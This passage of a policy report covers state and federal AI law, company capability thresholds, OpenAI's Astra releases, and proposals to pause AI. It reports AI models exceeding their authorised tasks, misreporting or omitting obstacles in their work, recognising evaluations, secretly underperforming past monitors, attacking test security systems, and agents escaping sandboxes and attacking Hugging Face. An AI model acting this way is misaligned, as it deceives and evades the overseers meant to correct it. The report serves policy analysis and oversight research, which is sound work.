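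| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | A duty to prevent catastrophe, and a government power to block releases |

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the scope of the June draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft, and both backed the FRONTIER Act the following month. Obernolte said the later bill would keep oversight up to date "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft would restrict frontier developers more than any state law now does, so companies that wanted preemption to escape regulation could end up with a stricter rule.

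The best argument for preemption is that differing state laws could burden companies that will never train a frontier model. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most of these have nothing to do with catastrophe. If each state defines AI differently and requires its own notices, tests and records, a ten-person company that sells software for sorting job applications may need a lawyer before it can afford a second engineer. Google can comply with 50 sets of rules much more easily, so a patchwork of state laws may protect the largest companies from competition.

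The state laws also face a democratic objection. Developers usually build one version of a model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who can't vote there. Thierer objected to Sacramento and Albany "dictating AI policy for the entire nation".

These arguments are much weaker against the three frontier laws. The heavier duties don't apply to a company with ten employees. The laws also share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", so a large developer could meet most of their requirements with one safety plan, one auditor and a 72-hour reporting rule. A developer that sells its models in Europe is already subject to rules that cover more models and more kinds of harm.

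The June draft fit the argument especially badly because it would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models", which mainly affect large developers. Rules on how employers or insurers use AI are more likely to burden small companies, and the draft would have left many of those in place. A supporter could reply that states have always regulated employment and insurance, whereas a model trained once and sold everywhere is naturally for Congress to regulate. That is a good case for a federal law on frontier models, but it doesn't justify removing the state laws before a federal one exists.

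Advocates of AI safety also argue that blocking state laws could leave the public exposed to the dangers of AI. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the states' power to act for ten years and put nothing in its place. If Congress had then failed to agree, as it often does, developers would have had no binding rules on catastrophic risk. A weak federal rule would raise a similar problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

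Illinois is a small example of preemption with a replacement. SB 315 stops the state's cities and counties from making their own AI rules, but the state's rules for large developers apply throughout Illinois. Legislators accepted that a patchwork of rules can be a nuisance and dealt with it by writing a common rule.

Congress had not reached that kind of agreement by the November midterms. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far their bill should go. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith and co-authors expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

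## Capability thresholds and evaluations at AI companies

The safety frameworks that the state laws require began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, so if a company follows its framework, a halt should affect only models that tests have found dangerous.

### How a framework works

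A company first decides which abilities to look for. OpenAI tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it decided that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later, so the companies disagree even about which dangers to test for.

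The company then defines how much of an ability is too much. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

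OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced a file that, when opened in the browser, broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer.

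Finally, the company decides whether to continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is also dangerous in the laboratory. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and top management can reject its advice.

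Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked in much the same way, requiring a set of safeguards for each level of ability. It now relies more on disclosure. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on a roadmap of safety goals, reports on risk, and outside review of those reports. Google DeepMind tests for early signs that a model is approaching a "critical capability level". If a model has reached one, the company reviews a written argument that the model is safe before releasing it.

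### What became of the promises to halt

Anthropic made the plainest promise, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a 2023 commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry, and included an appendix of commitments about competitors.

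| Company | Early promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level | 2026: whether it delays depends partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: release nothing above "medium" risk | 2025: release High models with safeguards, and perhaps Critical ones if a rival already has |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: hold back a model, or take other precautions, if it reaches a test threshold before safeguards are ready | 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

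The change at OpenAI that Fortune (2025) reported was smaller than it looks. The 2023 levels measured the risk remaining after safeguards, while the later ones measure what a model can do before safeguards are applied, so a model rated High today might have been rated medium in 2023. However, the exception for a rival's release did weaken OpenAI's limit, because it made that limit depend on the least careful company in the market.

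All three companies came to make their promises depend on what their competitors do, because a company that stops alone loses customers to those that continue, perhaps without making anyone safer. None of these changes followed a finding that AI had become less dangerous. Competitive pressure tends to loosen a company's rules, which is the opposite of a regulatory ratchet.

### Astra: safeguards first, then release

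OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. It had not finished testing, but it considered that doubt enough reason to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

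OpenAI continued much of the work, running smaller training jobs under the new controls and moving its safety research to the secure systems first. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. By then it had isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet and expanded its automatic monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. If the monitors detected a likely serious breach, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

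OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that could interrupt it. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

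Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's release with Anthropic's more restrictive release of Mythos in April, which gave access only to selected organisations. Limiting access keeps a model away from most criminals and gives defenders time to repair the flaws it finds. Limiting access offers less protection against a model that exceeds its instructions, because that can happen when a trusted customer is using it or inside the company.

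### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next decision was about how a model behaved. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also failed to check back for further directions.

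The fault was closely connected with the model's persistence, which customers wanted. Beaumont (2026) explained in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a program fails to run, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a security rule.

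OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and never released it, but kept working on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade. They lost little by waiting, because the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

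The delay may not have solved the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved one model partly for misreporting its actions, then released another that was also less candid than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

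### Strong evidence of ability

Capability tests are better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't. A model that breaks into a test network has demonstrated that it can, even if it recognized the test. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or it may have deliberately underperformed.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, are among the more convincing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the Institute reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well defended and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never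 succeeded, and until April no model had beaten even the Institute's small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the Institute had intended. Even so, the result closely matches the second part of OpenAI's definition, which describes a new attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The Institute concluded that the result supported the Critical rating.

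But the Institute switched the models' safeguards off, so its result does not show how dangerous the released product is, which depends on how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the higher rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and avoid losing the account.

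### Models that suspect a test

Tests of what a model tends to do can be misleading, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

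Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects signs of a test, but otherwise misbehaves half the time. If it detects such signs in 96% of test cases, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of all test cases. In real work, where there might be fewer such signs, the rate could be anywhere up to 50%.

The testers could look only at the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, but that would leave them with 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also be suspicious without mentioning it.

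This is an extreme example. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and a well-behaved model would act the same either way. But such suspicion makes encouraging results hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk as low. Some or all of the improvement may be real, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater tendency to voice suspicion of being tested made its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

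OpenAI has the same difficulty. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra very hard or impossible tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz considers it highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without putting this into words, and its system card reports more signs of such awareness.

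Tests that closely resemble ordinary work give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes down, but that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information and, when told to secretly underperform on a test, could do so without the monitors noticing.

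A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so the quality of those tests matters more to whether thresholds work than any single decision to delay. The evidence from tests is good for cyberattacks and much weaker for the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

### Vague limits and movable ones

Safety advocates object that the companies write the rules, judge their own evaluations and can change the thresholds. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Some revisions are improvements, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse. But a company can also revise a limit just as one of its models reaches it. One proposed remedy is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

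Vague wording gives a company similar freedom without any revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, argues that the High threshold for cyberattacks depends on a model automating attacks, although a model could greatly strengthen human attackers long before it could automate their work. The analysis also found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said in September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging this claim.

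The same analysis gives a reason to worry less about misuse. Small abuses will probably come before large ones, so a company that runs a model on its own computers should have time to withdraw it. Withdrawal doesn't help when a model causes harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Accelerationists can also object to vague standards. If no one knows what counts as safe enough, cautious staff can always ask for more evidence, and a delay of weeks can become one of years. So far the companies' record supports the safety advocates more, since commercial pressure has mostly weakened the promises and the delays have been short. Delays could grow longer if nobody knew how to build a missing safeguard.

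### When a threshold becomes an open-ended halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI did this for Astra in weeks because much of the work was ordinary security engineering. People know how to disconnect a computer from the internet and can test the result by trying to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's own AI agents tested the new defences this way. The agents found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, and each discovery gave engineers a specific flaw to fix.

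Nobody has a comparable way to check that a very capable model will behave as its developers intend. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such a case "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI. A company that refused to train without a rigorous safety case might not be able to train anything for years.

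The same threshold can therefore lead to two very different measures, which differ on four of the five questions.

| Question | If a safeguard is known | If no safeguard is known |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it cover? | One model or training run | That model and every more capable one the company would build |
| What triggers it? | A test result, or a doubt that tests cannot remove | The same |
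| What ends it? | A safeguard that passes its own tests | A research breakthrough, or a lower standard |
| What enforcement does it need? | Managers willing to lose a few weeks | Managers willing to fall behind their competitors for years |
| What does it cost outside its target? | Short delays and some interrupted work | The benefits of all later models |

Accelerationists are right that a framework can look like a targeted measure but contain a pause with no end date, which nobody notices until a model reaches the threshold. Safety advocates may also be right that the length of the halt would reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a flaw in the rule. The framework should at least specify in advance what evidence would allow work to resume, and what the company will do if that evidence never comes.

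By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models, according to the Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not say how many held each view, so its report is better evidence of a serious dispute than of a consensus.

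Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop releases but not development, and it could satisfy a framework that focuses on release. The public would lose the benefits of the new models, while the company would still risk an accident in its own laboratory and would gain a growing advantage over everyone else. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

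## Calls to pause or prohibit advanced AI

Some campaigners doubt that AI companies will ever stop voluntarily and want governments to make them. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill in September 2026, Sanders's office noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop if their models became too capable for their safeguards. It presented the bill as a way to make the companies keep their promises, though Anthropic had by then dropped its unconditional one.

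A government halt would apply to every developer in the country, regardless of a particular model's test results. Its effect on technology would therefore depend mostly on which systems it covered and when it ended.

### Four proposals side by side

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) has about 134,000 signatures. The activist group PauseAI (2024) published a plan for a worldwide treaty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises what their bill would do.

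| Proposal | What it would stop | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | After "at least 6 months" |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "the development of superintelligence" | Not before scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | When "we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control" |
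| Sanders and Casar's pause, 2026 | "advanced AI development" | When a new federal regulator has "established clear rules and model review processes" |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, 2026 | Superintelligence | Never |

Only the 2023 letter gave a duration, a minimum of six months. The signatories wanted developers to use that time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the Institute acknowledged that the broader work on regulation would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

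The end of the Sanders-Casar pause would be the easiest to verify, since anyone could see whether a regulator exists and has published its rules. The pause could still last for years if Congress were slow to fund the regulator. After the pause, developers would submit their plans before starting work and would need approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

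The conditions in the 2025 statement are harder to test. Pollsters could measure public support and agreement among scientists, but the statement doesn't specify how much of either is enough or who decides. PauseAI's pause might never end, because it would allow training only if developers could guarantee safety. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI says, "we should never allow training of such systems". PauseAI's revised proposal (2025) calls the pause "temporary" but keeps the same condition for ending it.

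### How much AI they would cover

The Institute wrote in the 2023 letter that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and said in its FAQs that people could keep using products already on the market. The proposal was narrow in March 2023, when it would have stopped the next generation of models and very few developers could train anything stronger than GPT-4. The same threshold covers far more models today, and a pause would now stop developers from replacing ones that people use every day. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to be more capable. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

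PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size, and gives a billion parameters as an example. A model that small can run on a phone. The pause would exempt specialised systems, such as those that look for cancer in scans.

The Sanders-Casar ban covers more than its name suggests. The 3 September summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas the term usually means AI that outperforms the best humans. Reports on the bill three weeks later mention only AI that exceeds human ability, but Roll Call adds that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Current models have already misreported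 their own work to users, so a strict regulator might decide the ban covers them.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". But the penalties would make developers wary of work close to what the bill bans. A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and the regulator would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some staff at leading companies support the bill anyway, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

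Narrow calls can also be cited in support of broader ones. In March 2026 Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement among its reasons. Neither text opposes data centres, which also run the existing models that the Institute was willing to leave in use.

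### Bostrom's case against a long delay

The strongest argument against a long pause is that people will die waiting for cures that advanced AI might have found. Bostrom (2026) models this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers what would be best for people alive now, whereas his older essay on astronomical waste was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

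Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during surgery, but will die of heart disease without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and disease, and everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. An immediate launch increases life expectancy as long as the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk of extinction below 97%.

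That figure depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. If it gave them 60 years of remaining life instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In a later version of the model, extra years count for less as life gets longer.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so he also works out how long to wait. Safety research reduces the risk over time, but people continue to die. Let *p* be the risk if developers launched today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m* be the current death rate, which he sets at 1/40 or 2.5% a year, and *n* the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. The best number of years to wait is

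*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, a long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research hardly reduces the risk, waiting achieves little, and if research reduces it very quickly, a short wait is enough. Even when a long wait makes sense, a large risk remains at the end of it. The 9.4-year wait ends when the risk has fallen from 50% to 19%, so the developers would go ahead with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

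Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which overstates the harm of short delays. The actual rate is about 0.73%, or 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to more than 11 years. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than this, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the result is still very sensitive to the assumed death rate.

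### Where Bostrom would put a pause

Bostrom supports some pauses. In his more detailed models, safety researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. They make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, until the easier problems run out. The best plan in these models, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system quickly and then wait for months or a few years before using it widely.

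In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This provides an evidence-based condition for ending the pause, which most campaigners' proposals lack, but it relies on tests that a model could recognise as tests.

A further weakness of pausing only before release is the assumption that all the danger comes at launch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. If a more capable system could escape from the laboratory in the same way, much of the risk would come from building it, and a pause before release would come too late. Dickens (2026) gives a different reason to pause earlier, arguing in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that countries will find it harder to agree on a halt if they wait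 for human-level AI. That is plausible, since companies would have more money and political influence by then, and governments would have more to gain from continuing.

The best timing also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, while a healthy young person can wait longer. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour waiting much longer, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

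Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more limited. He warns in a preface to the forum version that an overall judgement would need to include other important factors. He planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but set it aside. One reader in a discussion of the paper still expected people to quote its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration.

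### When future generations count

A simpler calculation shows how much that missing analysis matters. As in the earlier estimate of the harm from delay, waiting another year benefits people now alive only if it reduces the risk by more than the share of them who die in a year, about 0.73 percentage points.

Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of waiting cuts it by a fifth. The first year removes two percentage points, the fifth 0.82 and the sixth only 0.66. People now alive should therefore wait five years and accept the remaining risk of 3.3%. About 300 million people would die during the wait, but the lower risk would save about 550 million lives on average.

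Each percentage point of risk matters more when future people count too, so a longer wait becomes worthwhile.

| Whose lives count | Smallest yearly cut worth waiting for | Best wait | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.73 points | 5 years | 3.3% |
| Also ten future people for each person now alive | 0.067 points | 16 years | 0.28% |
| Also 10^23 future people | Almost nothing | 140 years | Almost nothing |
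| The same, if waiting has its own 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1 points | 14 years | 0.44% |

With 10^23 future people, the deaths of people now alive barely affect the result. The last row adds the possibility that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends humanity during the wait, on the assumption that superintelligence would remove those dangers. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but including it shortens the wait by more than a century. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier model, weighs the risk from AGI against such other dangers and finds that even a risk of a few percent from AGI can be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

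The two moral views disagree most if safety research stops making progress. People who care only about those now alive should then launch at once, because people would die during the wait and AI would get no safer. People who also count future generations could reasonably refuse to launch for as long as the danger from AI exceeded the other dangers they faced. PauseAI's willingness to wait forever makes sense on the second view but is very hard to justify on the first.

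### Whether a pause would end

A pause meant to be short could become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human DNA as examples that may never end. The Future of Life Institute lists both cases in a footnote to its 2023 letter as evidence that society can pause a dangerous technology. They support that claim, but they are poor evidence that society knows how to resume a technology it has paused.

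Bostrom suggests that leaders could delay advanced AI indefinitely without ever deciding to. Each time a launch date arrived, they might find a reason to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each group would prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group would have taken over.

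Public indifference could make a pause harder to end. A reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* argued that a pause would hardly disturb ordinary life, unlike the Covid lockdowns, which many people came to hate. That would make a pause easier to begin, but governments might also face less pressure to end it than they did with the lockdowns. People who die because a cure came ten years late will not know that a pause was responsible, so they can't campaign against it. Similarly, few people blamed the nuclear regulator for pollution from coal.

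Katja Grace's reply, that people won't forget about such a useful technology, is stronger for AI than for cloning. Few people wanted a cloned child, while AI already has a huge market and companies that would lobby to resume development. Her view that too much regulation would do comparatively little harm is reasonable if the risk is high and future generations count. But on Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent halt would deprive everyone now alive of more than a thousand years of life.

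Investors might not return after a pause ended, as wolajacy argued. Progress would then resume slowly, and a two-year pause could delay the benefits by ten years. Governments could reduce this risk by letting companies keep selling and improving their existing products, as the 2023 letter proposed, but no rule can guarantee that people will invest.

### A sudden jump after the pause

Another objection is that progress might resume too fast. If companies keep building data centres and researchers keep finding better training methods during a pause, they will be able to train a far more powerful model as soon as it ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. For example, if the largest possible training run grows fourfold each year, then after a three-year pause developers could jump to a run 64 times as large as the last one, without having studied the two generations of models in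 between.

Governments could avoid the jump by lifting the pause in stages, for example by limiting each training run to at most twice the size of the one before. To do that, they would need reliable control of computing power. Alternatively, they could slow the growth of computing power during the pause, but that would burden many people besides AI developers.

In its long-term plans, PauseAI expects that anyone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, and it wants governments to consider limiting the publication of new training methods and progress in computer hardware, including chip design, chip-making equipment, photonic chips and quantum computing. Scientists in every field use computers, so permanent limits on hardware progress would come much closer to halting technology in general than a pause on frontier models would.

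The fear of an overhang is partly at odds with the fear that investment won't return after a pause. If investors leave, companies will build fewer data centres, so AI capabilities will jump less when development resumes. Both harms could still occur, but an overhang is more likely after a short pause that everyone expects to end, and a lasting loss of investment is more likely after a long one.

### "Pause to do what?"

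In a post on X on 3 September, Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves in secret. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover. "Pause to do what?" he asked, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He expected that a global halt would be hard to sustain and that computing power would accumulate during it. He would support a pause with a clear purpose, such as ensuring that the AI systems about to start improving AI were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors.

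Sanders answers that a regulator would use the pause to write rules. Patel objects that rules alone may not make anyone better at alignment. However, Patel's own test for a useful pause may already be nearly met. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High for AI self-improvement, and nobody can yet check reliably that such a model is aligned.

Elmore and De Simone, who led PauseAI's American branch, give the most ambitious answer. They argue that a pause is itself progress because progress in a technology, as with aircraft, means making it safer as well as getting it to market. During a pause, people would do research and decide what they wanted from AI. They say that solving alignment would not be enough to end the pause, and suggest that the world might also need trustworthy institutions, plans for mass unemployment, a cultural shift towards caring about future generations,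 and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum.

These are reasonable goals, but nobody could say when most of them had been met. No government has ever held a global referendum, and a cultural shift has no definite end point. People introduced electricity, antibiotics and the internet without meeting conditions like these. Elmore and De Simone reply that superintelligence is different because it could have goals of its own. That may justify stricter conditions, but there would still be no way to test whether most of these had been met.

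### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, offers a way to prepare for a pause without starting one. He starts from the argument that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that building the next one too soon could lead to human extinction. He argues that someone who admits this could realistically happen, but rejects all restraint, is in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

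Governments should therefore at least be able to slow AI if the evidence becomes more worrying. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". It leads to far fewer deaths than a pause does, so it largely avoids Bostrom's objection. People who think the risk is low may also find it worthwhile, if they accept that they could be wrong.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping AI, from "green-lighting", or approving further progress once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise between countries, because inspectors may need to see secrets that their own governments would like to have. Countries might therefore agree to stop first and work out later how to resume. But if the halt began to fail before they had done so, they would have to work it out quickly. Better algorithms would make the halt more likely to fail, because researchers can develop them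 with little equipment and each improvement makes any computing power outside the agreement more dangerous.

He also worries that restraint could concentrate power in a few governments or companies, or give an advantage to authoritarian countries. President Trump cares most about the second danger. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Future of Life Institute answered this concern in 2023 by saying that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer gets weaker as the pause gets longer, so a halt with no end date depends much more on an international agreement than the original proposal did.

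### How close this comes to technological stasis

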